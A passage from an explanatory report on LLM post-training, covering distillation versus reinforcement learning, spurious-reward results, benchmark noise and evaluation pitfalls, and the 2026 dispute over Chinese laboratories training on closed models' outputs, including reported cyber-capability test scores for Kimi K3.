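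*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) also reports that some test scores peaked after a few steps of merging and then declined, so no single stopping point suits every skill. In the second merging stage, NVIDIA limited the penalty for a token to which the teacher assigns a very low probability to 0.22, the limit that results from a target made up of 20% of the teacher's probability and 80% of the student's. In the earlier example, this limit would change the reward for the wrong product "92" from −4.61 to −0.22, which makes training steadier but corrects the error more slowly.

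Long answers can also outweigh short ones in training. *Open-MOPD* (2026) limits mathematics and code answers to about 16,000 tokens and instruction-following answers to about 2,000. Without some correction, a mathematics answer could contribute eight times as many scored tokens as an instruction-following answer when both are at their limits. The paper addresses imbalance between the three domains with reward weights that aim for an equal third each.

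### The compute saved by merging

Liu and colleagues point out that developers of frontier models adopt this recipe in their reports without measuring whether the whole pipeline takes less compute than joint RL. They made that comparison with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. The two-domain version covered mathematics and code, and the four-domain version added instruction following and general knowledge.

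| | Two domains | Four domains |
|---|---|---|
| Training the specialists | 10.7 EFLOP | 14.4 EFLOP |
| Merging them | 0.55 EFLOP | 1.15 EFLOP |
| Merging, relative to specialist training | 5.2% | 8.0% |
| Total compute saved in matching joint GRPO | 42.0% | 31.6% |

The merged students matched their specialists, and joint GRPO did not reach their performance within the budget tested. These totals include training the teachers, which the reductions from distilling a single model do not.

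Each specialist had its own training settings, which probably accounts for some of the advantage, though being able to choose those settings separately is also one of the recipe's benefits. The saving was smaller with four domains than with two. Two results from one small model are not enough to establish whether the saving would shrink further with ten specialists or disappear at the scale of DeepSeek-V4.

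The teachers' origin mattered far more than their general ability. The ordinary post-trained Qwen3-8B was the strongest model overall, but it worked poorly as the only teacher. In the two-domain experiment, its student peaked at 26.7%, well below joint GRPO. In the four-domain experiment, the student collapsed to 0% in mathematics, code, knowledge and instruction following, and wrote extremely long answers.

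### Where merged skills stop working

A model that merges specialists through distillation can match them on familiar tasks and still get worse at others. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, with Qwen3-8B as the student. The distilled students reached 96% to 103% of their teachers' scores on mathematics similar to the training data, but scored 2% to 16% below the model they started from on harder competition problems.

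Part of that loss follows from how the researchers chose the harder tests, which were those where at least one of the three RL specialists scored below 97% of the starting model's score. But even when the teacher was Qwen3-32B, which was better than the student on most of these tests, the students still ended 3.7% below their starting point.

Skills that transfer separately may also fail to work together. In one experiment, a student learned code from one teacher and long documents from another, and improved at both. Yet it scored 44% on questions about long programs, the same as before, while the two teachers scored 50% and 58%. Across three such combinations, the merged students ended 18% to 24% below the best teacher. Moonshot reports that reinforcement learning across domains and effort levels helps Kimi K3 combine skills, so broader training may reduce the problem. However, Wang, Zhou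 and colleagues also ran a smaller test on a 235-billion-parameter model and did not find that the problem became minor.

In the same mathematics experiments, joint RL left the average score on the harder tests 15.7 points below the starting model, compared with 11.2 points for merging. More varied data helped most. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the school word problems with a broader set of mathematics and kept Qwen3-32B as the teacher, the student scored higher than it had at the start on all five tests.

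### Creating an ability and moving it

In these pipelines, reinforcement learning creates most of the new ability, and distillation transfers it to the model that people use. The two methods are hard to rank because they do different jobs. Distillation can't replace the reinforcement learning that produced a specialist model, and continuing reinforcement learning in one joint run seems to be an inefficient way to combine what the specialists have learned.

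Wang, Zhou and colleagues illustrate the difference with a tiny model and artificial arithmetic. Students merged from imperfect teachers improved quickly, then plateaued at 80% to 90% accuracy on new combinations of operations. Joint RL was slower but eventually overtook them, because a program checked the model's answers and the model had no teacher's mistakes to copy.

How a specialist is trained also affects how well distillation transfers its ability. In *TRAIN4MERGE*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of teachers from the same 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, one with SFT and one with RL. On mobile app tasks, the two teachers had nearly equal success rates, 22.8% for SFT and 23.4% for RL. The SFT teacher's student reached 19.9%, keeping less than half of its teacher's gain over the starting model, while the RL teacher's student reached 24.2%, higher than its teacher. The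 gaps in visual reasoning and in locating items on a screen were under one point but also favoured RL. The RL teachers' weights had moved less from the starting model's, which may have made these teachers easier for students to imitate.

A laboratory that can afford both methods therefore has to decide which abilities to create by RL, and whether the specialist models stay close enough to the student for distillation to transfer those abilities. Whether RL or distillation is better matters less to such a laboratory than to a developer who wants one small model for one subject, has access to a stronger model and can pay for only one kind of training.

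## What comparisons between open models can show

When one open model scores higher than another, the training method may not be the reason, because the models usually differ in base model, training data and budget too. This limits what can be learned from the tables of rival models' test scores that developers usually publish with a new open model, which supporters of a training method cite as evidence for it. DeepSeek's comparison on Qwen2.5-32B and Alibaba's on an 8-billion-parameter student are exceptions, because each team trained the same starting model once by distillation and once by reinforcement learning.

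### Three common claims

People often claim that a small distilled model beats a much larger one. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) compares VibeThinker-1.5B, from the Chinese company Sina Weibo, with models including DeepSeek-R1, and argues that reasoning depends less on size than people had believed. To test that, researchers would have to give the larger model the same specialised training. They could credit distillation only after training the same small base model without a teacher, using equal compute.

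Another claim is that reinforcement learning on a base model is enough, without SFT first. After DeepSeek-R1-Zero, several teams supported this by comparing small Qwen models before and after training. The control they needed was the ordinary instruction-tuned version of the same base. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested all three versions under the same conditions. These are their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with Oat-Zero as the model trained by reinforcement learning:

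| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.7% | 8.7% | 64.3% | 29.0% |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0% | 8.8% | 79.4% | 43.8% |
| Instruction-tuned | 15.7% | 10.7% | 82.9% | 41.3% |

Oat-Zero scored 15 points higher than its base model on MATH-500, but Alibaba's own instruction-tuned model scored higher still. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning remains superior. Their results for Oat-Zero are mixed, however, since it beat the instruction-tuned model on AIME 2024 and OlympiadBench.

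The third claim is that a model can improve without human data. *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (2026) computes the reward from the model's own gradients, without an answer key, and reports that Qwen2.5-7B's average score on mathematics tests rose from 42.6% to 69.8%. Testing such a claim requires two comparison runs, one with rewards based on the correct answers and one with a meaningless reward.

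*Co-rewarding* (2025) includes the run with true answers. On GSM8K, the school word problems, Qwen2.5-3B rose from 19.5% to 82.2% when rewarded for matching true answers, and to 80.5% when rewarded for its own confidence. A model is unlikely to learn that much arithmetic from its own confidence. The starting score is also suspiciously low, because Song and colleagues had measured 48.8% for an older Qwen base model half the size. Much of the gain probably came from the model learning to give answers in a form the marking program could read.

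### Random rewards that raise scores

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the missing control in *Spurious Rewards*, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps and changing only the reward rule. One rule rewarded any response that put something in the final-answer box, another gave rewards at random with even odds, and a third rewarded only a particular wrong answer.

| What earned the reward | Rise on MATH-500 | Rise on AIME 2024 |
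|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 points | 15.3 points |
| Chosen wrong answer | 24.1 points | 10.2 points |
| Coin toss | 21.4 points | 10.2 points |
| Any boxed answer | 13.8 points | 10.3 points |

Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed about the same or got worse when trained with meaningless rewards. The OLMo models improved substantially only when the reward depended on the correct answer.

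Shao and colleagues attribute the result with coin-toss rewards to GRPO's clipping, which usually limits a token's probability to 1.2 times its old value. A token at 0.10 reaches that limit at 0.12, but a token at 0.90 can't reach it, because its limit would be 1.08. Random rewards push tokens up as often as down, and clipping cuts off more of the upward pushes on rare tokens. Training therefore shifts the model towards what it already tends to write.

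Qwen2.5-Math often writes its solutions as Python code, without running the code. It did this in 65% of its answers before training and in more than 90% afterwards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and the others 28.0%. But the shift to code explains only part of the gain. At those accuracies, the overall score would be 49.4% before training and 57.6% with code in 90% of answers. Even if every answer used code, the score would be 60.9%, while the coin-toss run reached about 71%.

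The low starting score probably accounts for some of the rest. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same base model with tuned settings. Against that baseline, coin-toss rewards add 6.5 points and correct rewards add 14.2, so the coin toss no longer comes close to matching correct rewards. The comparison is rough, because the trained models might also have scored higher with tuned settings. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make the same objection to several papers on reinforcement learning, including the coin-toss study, and argue that training should at least beat good prompting, which requires no training. A follow-up post from the same team as the coin-toss study, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that an irrelevant prompt alone raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt.

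The effect also appears outside Qwen. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints of OLMo 2 from before and during mid-training, a late stage of base-model training on selected, task-focused text. In each of 16 runs, they gave two checkpoints the same stored answers and the same random rewards. The earlier checkpoint, from the end of ordinary pretraining, had generated the answers and gained 0.6 points on average. The later one, from just after the start of mid-training, gained 4.5. In its best run, the later checkpoint rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, so reporting only that run would have greatly overstated the typical gain.

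Mao and colleagues used newly generated arithmetic problems, so leaked questions can't fully explain these gains. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that meaningless rewards helped Llama on two kinds of puzzle where it almost never used code, so code can't fully explain the gains either, at least in Llama. Researchers haven't agreed on the mechanism, but the practical advice doesn't depend on it. The version of *Spurious Rewards* published at ICML, a machine learning conference, recommends testing new methods on several model families and including a run with meaningless rewards.

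### What the base model has already seen

Developers now often train "base" models on reasoning traces as well as ordinary text. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe adding instructions and reasoning traces to 100 billion tokens of mid-training. The 7-billion-parameter model's average on mathematics tests rose from 23.5 to 59.8 during that stage, before any post-training. An experiment that applies reinforcement learning to such a model can't show that reasoning emerges without examples of it.

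The base model's training data may also have included the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that MATH-500 questions had leaked into Qwen2.5's training data, and that on fresh problems only correct rewards consistently improved scores. Shao and colleagues' results fit this. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed scores by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

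### Settings, judges and selected variants

The same model can get very different scores depending on how researchers run the test. In the release reports that Hochlehnert and colleagues compared, DeepSeek averaged scores over 64 answers of up to 32,768 tokens, while Oat-Zero's developers used one answer of up to 3,000. When Hochlehnert and colleagues varied one setting at a time, adjusting the sampling temperature changed scores by up to 15 points, and switching computing clusters changed them by up to 8.

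The prompt can matter even more. Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026), in *Limite 1B*, tested their mathematical base model with and without a marker that prompts it to start reasoning. The marker raised its AIME 2024 score from 3.3% to 15.5% but lowered its GSM8K score from 80.5% to 46.1%. They suspect that the worked examples in the GSM8K prompt were a poor fit for the test.

Release tables often combine scores from several test set-ups. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3.5-4B at 84.0% on AIME 2026, while Prignano and colleagues list it at 89.7%. Both teams took their figures from published results instead of testing the model. A new model scoring 87% would rank above Qwen3.5-4B in the first table and below it in the second.

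Chat comparisons also depend on the judge. AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge tended to score longer answers higher, so its developers later introduced a length-controlled score, which estimates the result for answers of equal length. Old AlpacaEval scores are therefore not directly comparable with length-controlled ones, and some apparent gains from preference training came partly from longer answers.

Developers can also choose which model to enter. On the leaderboard Chatbot Arena, users vote between answers from two anonymous models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private variants there before releasing Llama 4, and that some companies could withdraw scores they didn't like. If 27 variants are equally good, measurement noise will make the best score about two standard errors too high on average. The paper also estimates that OpenAI and Google each received about a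 fifth of the site's data. In its experiments, even limited extra data from the site brought relative gains of up to 112% on ArenaHard, a test built from similar requests.

### The noise in thirty questions

Many of these comparisons rely on AIME, which has 30 questions a year, so one question is worth 3.3 points. If a model answers each question once, the standard error of its score is:

Standard error = √( p × (1 − p) / n )

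If a model with a true success rate of 70% answers 30 questions, the standard error of its score is 8.4 percentage points. It will score below 62% or above 78% about a third of the time.

Developers reduce this noise by averaging many answers to each question, but that removes only part of it. Suppose a model solves 18 of the questions 95% of the time, six of them half the time and the other six 15% of the time, for an average of 70%. The standard errors, in points, are then:

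| Answers per question | From sampling answers | From the choice of questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| 64 | 0.7 | 5.9 | 6.0 |

With 64 answers per question, the score is precise for those 30 questions but still an uncertain guide to performance on another year's competition. Comparing two models on the same questions removes some of the remaining noise, because questions that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends ways for developers to measure and report this uncertainty. Averaging does not correct for leaked questions, a poor prompt or luck in the training run. Such luck had a large effect on the results of Mao and colleagues' experiment.

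Hochlehnert and colleagues retested published models, running each one ten times on each AIME. The models included DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B and several versions that other teams had trained further with reinforcement learning. The original scored 28.7% on AIME 2024. Open-RS1 scored 28.9%, although its developers had reported large gains. DeepScaleR scored 37.0%, and it also led the original by about 8 points on AIME 2025.

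One of their arguments understates the gains because it compares average improvements with the spread of single runs. The average of ten runs is about three times as precise as one run, so the 7.6-point gain of another version, FastCuRL, is nearly four standard errors and hard to explain by sampling noise. The gain shrank to 4.7 points on AIME 2025, so some overfitting to the older test is still plausible.

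They also conclude that SFT on reasoning traces generalises better than reinforcement learning. The best of their 7-billion-parameter SFT models, OpenThinker2, scored 41.0% on AIME 2025, against 15.7% for the best model trained from the Qwen2.5-7B base with reinforcement learning alone. But the SFT models learned from larger reasoning models, and the comparison did not control for compute. The result agrees with the earlier findings in favour of distillation, but it is not an independent test of them at equal compute. OpenThinker2 also scored lower than its predecessor on three tests that its announcement left out, including MATH-500, where the score fell from 88.3% to 81.6%.

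### Open weights and open training

An open-weight release lets outsiders retest the finished model and detect an inflated score. A fully open release also includes the data, the code and the checkpoints saved between stages, which outsiders need to find out where an improvement came from. Alibaba, for example, has not released the base model behind Qwen3-32B, so outsiders cannot measure what post-training added.

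The Allen Institute for AI has published its training in this fuller way for several generations of models. *Tulu 3* (2024) presents post-training data, code and recipes, and reports approaches that failed as well as those that worked. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) gives scores for successive stages of training. In the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO raised the average over ten tests from 56.6 to 62.0. One test, which rose from 11.5 to 38.3, accounted for about half of that gain, so the average alone makes the improvement look much broader than it was.

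Ettinger and colleagues give the same breakdown for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think. The last two columns come from one continued run of reinforcement learning.

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | RL, 750 steps | RL, 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
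| PopQA (facts) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

A reader could use this table to argue for any of the stages, depending on the test. Of the stages after SFT, DPO gave the largest gain on code and reinforcement learning gave the largest on instruction following. On AlpacaEval, the longer run of reinforcement learning erased the entire gain from DPO. Performance had not fully levelled off when the team ran out of compute, so a table published after 750 steps would have understated what reinforcement learning could do.

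The stages also don't correspond exactly to the three routes. Other models wrote the reasoning traces for SFT. According to Prignano and colleagues, the preferred answers in the DPO pairs came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Both stages are therefore closer to distillation than to RLHF. The order of the stages matters too. Ettinger and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved the model more after DPO than directly after SFT, so the gain in each column isn't a fixed contribution from that method.

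Ettinger and colleagues measured how much scores on each test vary when it is repeated, which helps readers interpret small changes. The typical spread is about 1.5 points for GPQA, a science test, and 0.5 for AIME 2024 with 32 answers per question. But after reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model fell 3.0 points on AIME 2024 and rose 1.9 on AIME 2025. The repeated runs used the same questions, so their spread doesn't show how much results can differ between sets of questions.

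Other researchers can use the released checkpoints to study questions that the developers didn't. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares three lines of Olmo 3 models built from the same base: one that reasons at length, one that answers directly, and one trained with reinforcement learning but no SFT or DPO. It also switches off the written reasoning in the models that reason at length, to separate the effect of the trained weights from that of the format.

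### A strong result without a breakdown

VibeThinker-3B's success, by contrast, is hard to attribute. Sina Weibo released the model in June 2026. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on traces from "strong teacher models" that they don't name. They then used reinforcement learning for mathematics, code and science in turn, distilled the resulting checkpoints into one student, and finished with reinforcement learning on instructions.

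VibeThinker-3B scored 94.3% on AIME 2026, practically the same as the 94.2% Xu and colleagues list for DeepSeek-V3.2, which has 671 billion parameters. Prignano and colleagues got 93.9% when they tested VibeThinker-3B, so the score is not due to one laboratory's set-up. VibeThinker-3B scored only 70.2% on GPQA, against 82.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Xu and colleagues suggest that a small model can hold strong reasoning procedures but not broad knowledge.

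VibeThinker-3B also has a reported score of 97.1% on AIME 2026, but the model writes 32 solutions per question and checks the main claims in each, so this isn't comparable to scores for single answers. On recent LeetCode programming contests, VibeThinker-3B passed 123 of 128 submissions and GPT-5.2 passed 122. The submissions were four attempts at each of 32 problems, so the effective sample is much smaller than 128, and a difference of one submission doesn't show which model is better.

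Sebastian Raschka's *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* notes that the developers published neither the GPU hours nor controlled tests of every stage. VibeThinker-3B shows that a model of its size can reach this level in mathematics, but without those tests we can't tell whether the teachers' traces, the reinforcement learning or the final distillation mattered most.

### Checking a claim step by step

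Limite 1B, a mathematics model with about a billion parameters that Paradigma released in September 2026, scored 94.0% on AIME 2026, above the 91.7% listed for Qwen3.5-27B. Someone could cite this result as proof that reinforcement learning can make a model rival one 27 times its size, so it is a good test case for what comparisons between open models can show.

1. List what each stage learned from. Limite's base model trained on 237 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, including many reasoning traces. It then learned from 5.5 million solutions by VibeThinker-3B, matching the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position. DPO and three runs of reinforcement learning followed, with SFT on solutions from two larger Qwen models before the last run. Reinforcement learning was one ingredient among several.

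2. Compare the stages under the same settings. On AIME 2026, the base model scored 16.9% when told to reason, and the distilled model 81.7%. The three runs of reinforcement learning together added 6.5 points, but on BeyondAIME, a harder test, they added 15. The base model could write only 8,192 tokens, so part of the jump after distillation comes from longer answers. The limit also doubled at the later SFT stage, from about 61,000 tokens to 127,000, and Prignano and colleagues give results at both lengths in an appendix.

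3. Look for the same starting model trained another way. Prignano and colleagues don't report a version of Limite trained with reinforcement learning alone, or one distilled for longer with the same compute. They have released the base model, so another team could run both.

4. Compare the age of the questions with the age of the data. Most of the base model's text dates from before the end of 2025, and Prignano and colleagues removed overlaps with every test. But the teacher came out in June 2026, after the competition. On a set of research questions from May 2026, Limite scored 25.1%, below VibeThinker-3B at 29.8% and Qwen3.5-9B at 31.6%. Those questions may also demand more knowledge, so the lower score isn't proof of a leak.

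5. Check who tested the rivals. Prignano and colleagues ran most of the models with up to 9 billion parameters themselves, but they took Qwen3.5-27B's score from elsewhere. The comparison with VibeThinker-3B is therefore much safer than the one behind the claim.

6. Compare the gap with the noise. Limite's lead over Qwen3.5-27B is 2.3 points, less than one question. Its lead over its own teacher on the same test is 0.2.

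7. Include the teacher in the cost. Prignano and colleagues estimate Limite's training compute at 1,710 EFLOP, far below that of models with similar scores. That can't include training the teacher. A model with 3 billion parameters would need about 4,300 EFLOP to train on only as much text as Limite did.

8. Reduce the claim to what the evidence supports. A model with a billion parameters can match much larger ones on competition mathematics if it specialises in mathematics from the start and learns from a strong teacher. Reinforcement learning then helps, mostly on harder problems. The model's developers warn that outside mathematics it may misread a request or turn it into a mathematical problem, so it would be a poor choice for writing to a landlord.

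## The dispute over open models trained on closed models' outputs

Paradigma named VibeThinker-3B as the teacher for Limite 1B and published scores from before and after distillation, so outsiders can see how much the distillation helped. Sina Weibo didn't name the teachers it used for VibeThinker-3B. When a developer doesn't name the teacher, readers are likely to credit reinforcement learning or self-improvement with skills that came from another laboratory's model, and comparisons of the methods omit the teacher's cost. During 2026, American companies and officials accused several Chinese laboratories of large-scale training on answers from closed models such as Claude and GPT.

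### The accusations

In February 2026 OpenAI warned US lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to replicate its models and those of other American companies, according to Reuters' *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* (2026). Later that month Anthropic published figures in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, much of it aimed at coding and the use of tools. Anthropic's September figures, which EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) lists, are much larger:

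| Laboratory | February count | September count | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The counts come from Anthropic's own records. They are evidence that these laboratories collected a lot of text, but they don't show how much training on it improved a model.

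In an April memo, the White House accused mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale" copying, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the data collection, and give no measurement of how much distillation improved any model.

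Part of the advisory's timeline also conflicts with the models' release dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after the original R1. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions of V3, but not in the period the agencies give.

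Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents for evidence of training on closed models' outputs in China, as reported in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Qwen2.5-72B. In another, from April 2025, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. These researchers published what they did, so the review is good evidence that the practice is common. It is much weaker evidence about the flagship models, because their developers have more reason to keep quiet.

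### The replies

China's commerce ministry called the US claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments. Anthropic agrees that distillation is common and legitimate in general, but objects to competitors doing it covertly and against its terms.

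The parties disagree more about how much of Chinese models' progress distillation explains. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason these models have narrowed the gap. Anthropic makes the weaker claim that the advances depend on it "in significant part". Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to closed models' outputs would be a temporary setback for some laboratories and would hurt independent ones more than the big technology companies.

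All parties to the dispute have a stake in it. Anthropic sells the model outputs in question and campaigns for export controls on chips, and the open models' developers want credit for their own work.

### How much the teacher could explain

Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3 and opposes new restrictions on distillation, responded to the February figures in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Lambert judged DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, but estimated that Moonshot's and MiniMax's might total 150 to 400 billion tokens, at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Olmo 3's SFT data contained about 20 billion tokens, so Lambert thought that much data could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training, but still didn't consider it a crucial factor.

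The September figures weaken the first of those judgements, since DeepSeek's count for two weeks in July is about 80 times its February total. If Alibaba's exchanges were as long as Lambert assumed for the others, they would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. No developer needs that much text for SFT, so Alibaba would have had to discard most of it or use it for something else. Some of the traffic may have been ordinary work, since the US agencies report that MiniMax also used Claude Code to write its own software.

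At $15 per million output tokens, the price Moonshot charges for Kimi K3, the estimated 150 to 400 billion tokens would cost about $2 million to $6 million. The agencies call DeepSeek's published $5.6 million for V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of such data, which would be significant by comparison. Training the teacher costs far more. In a June letter to lawmakers, described by Lawfare, Anthropic called American research spending a "massive subsidy" to rivals. A developer comparing budgets needs to count only the cost of the tokens, but anyone asking whether reinforcement learning could have produced the same model without a teacher also has to count what it took to create the teacher.

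By summer 2026 Lambert thought distillation mattered less than it used to. *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* argues that a closed model's answers are most useful at the SFT stage, to start a model off in a new domain, and that most of the improvement after that comes from long reinforcement learning. Another company's model can't supply the rollouts for that later training, because the student has to generate them itself.

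A closed model could still grade another model's rollouts, and Anthropic reports that DeepSeek used Claude this way. Lambert and Brand reply in *Open models recap* that a large run has tens of millions of rollouts, which would make a frontier judge far too expensive and slow. Their point about speed is harder to answer, but the expense may be less of an obstacle than they suggest. If a judge read 20,000 tokens of each of 30 million rollouts and wrote 500 tokens about each, the grading would cost about $2 million at Kimi K3's prices of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. The strongest closed models may cost several times as much, and agents' rollouts can be much longer, but a company training a model with 2.8 trillion parameters might well pay for it.

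A closed model can also write the problems that a student model trains on. According to Anthropic, some of the exchanges may have been used to generate the tens of thousands of tasks that reinforcement learning needs. Lambert thinks good prompts are often the hardest part to obtain. A student model could then learn only from its own checked answers, and so meet every definition of self-improvement, even though a competitor's model wrote the problems.

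Olmo 3 Think is further evidence that the early stages matter, since it had reached most of its final AIME 2025 score by the end of SFT on other models' traces. Moonshot and DeepSeek probably do more reinforcement learning than Olmo's developers did, but nobody outside those companies knows what their models scored before that stage.

However, an open model could also have served as the teacher. Lambert and Brand note that researchers have struggled to improve on OpenThoughts 3 by replacing QwQ-32B with much stronger teachers. If an open teacher would have worked nearly as well, then little of the student's ability depends on Claude in particular, even if the student trained on Claude's answers.

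Lambert and Brand also argue that if distillation were enough, other developers could catch up with Kimi K3 by training on its outputs. They said this within about a week of K3's launch, before Moonshot had released the weights, when hardly anyone could have tried. A developer with a weaker base model would probably fail even with more time. Their other reasons for the narrowing gap are more persuasive: more computing power, including Chinese-made chips, fewer customers competing for it, more purchased training data, and the fact that catching up is easier than going first.

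### Kimi K3's uneven results

Some commentators have looked for signs of a teacher in the finished model. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot's launch announcement, puts the model behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but ahead of every other model tested. It did much worse when the British and American governments' AI testing institutes examined its cyber skills together. These are the results from UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), with the top score and GLM-5.2's zero from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*:

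| | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76% | 32% | 24% |
| Tasks, out of 41, where the attack reached the most severe level | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average step reached in a 32-step simulated attack | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

The Decoder suggests that distillation explains the contrast. Anthropic's safety filters block advanced requests about cyberattacks, so a dataset of Claude's answers would contain plenty of programming but very little about attacking computers. A model trained on it would then do well on ordinary benchmarks and badly on cyber tests. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards, so their tests revealed skills that outside developers could not have copied.

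The gap looks real. K3 also produced no verified solutions on the hardest problems in a separate test, Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. But a model never trained on a closed model's outputs could show the same pattern. A program can check whether an exploit works, so writing exploits is well suited to RLVR, but a laboratory has to build vulnerable systems for the model to practise on. If Moonshot built few of them, K3 would be weak at cyber tasks wherever its other skills came from.

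Open models also usually lag behind closed ones. The British institute had earlier estimated the lag in cyber skills at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, and K3 roughly fits that trend. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, also reports that the gap has been shrinking. Blocked answers don't explain why it has shrunk, or why K3 did so much better than GLM-5.2.

Mathematics is a further problem for the argument. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that K3 lags there too, and treats both gaps as possible signs of distillation. But Claude's filters don't block mathematics, and the US agencies list it among the skills Moonshot copied. If distillation can explain weaknesses both in skills the filters block and in skills they allow, then those weaknesses are little evidence of distillation.

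Part of the contrast may arise because the favourable results overstate K3's ability. Moonshot chose the benchmarks in its announcement and ran K3 in its own coding software on many of them. On one coding test, Fable 5 hit fallbacks on 35% of the tasks, and Moonshot acknowledges that this may have lowered Fable 5's score. Brand, who used K3 for programming work, placed it nearer to GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 than to the newest models. If K3's general ability is also some months behind, the contrast is smaller than it appears.

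The cyber result is therefore only weak evidence of heavy distillation. For example, 90% of heavily distilled models might show such a gap, along with 80% of models that were simply behind. In that case, a reader who thought the two explanations equally likely before the test should raise the probability of distillation from 50% to 53%.

There is also a dispute over which model was the teacher. The US agencies allege that Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5, while Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had any effect. Anthropic reports in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that one distillation case between December 2025 and August 2026 involved Fable or its more powerful sibling, Mythos. That is consistent with the agencies' claim, but the case could have happened after K3's launch on 16 July.

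### American models with Chinese teachers

American developers also build on Chinese models. Cursor started Composer 2.5 from the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which gave it far more of the original model than training on outputs would. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a series of such launches by prominent US developers.

Thinking Machines Lab pretrained its own model, Inkling, but used text from Kimi K2.5 to start the model's supervised fine-tuning, according to *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the investment firm Sequoia Capital. The firm complains that American developers may legally train their models on a Chinese open model's outputs, while the terms for GPT and Claude forbid the same use of those models' outputs.

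Credit is even harder to assign because a developer can honestly disclose which model's outputs it trained on and still not know where a skill came from. The US agencies allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K2, the predecessor of K2.5, on data from GPT-4o. If they are right, some of what Inkling learned from Kimi may have originated at OpenAI.

### What would settle it

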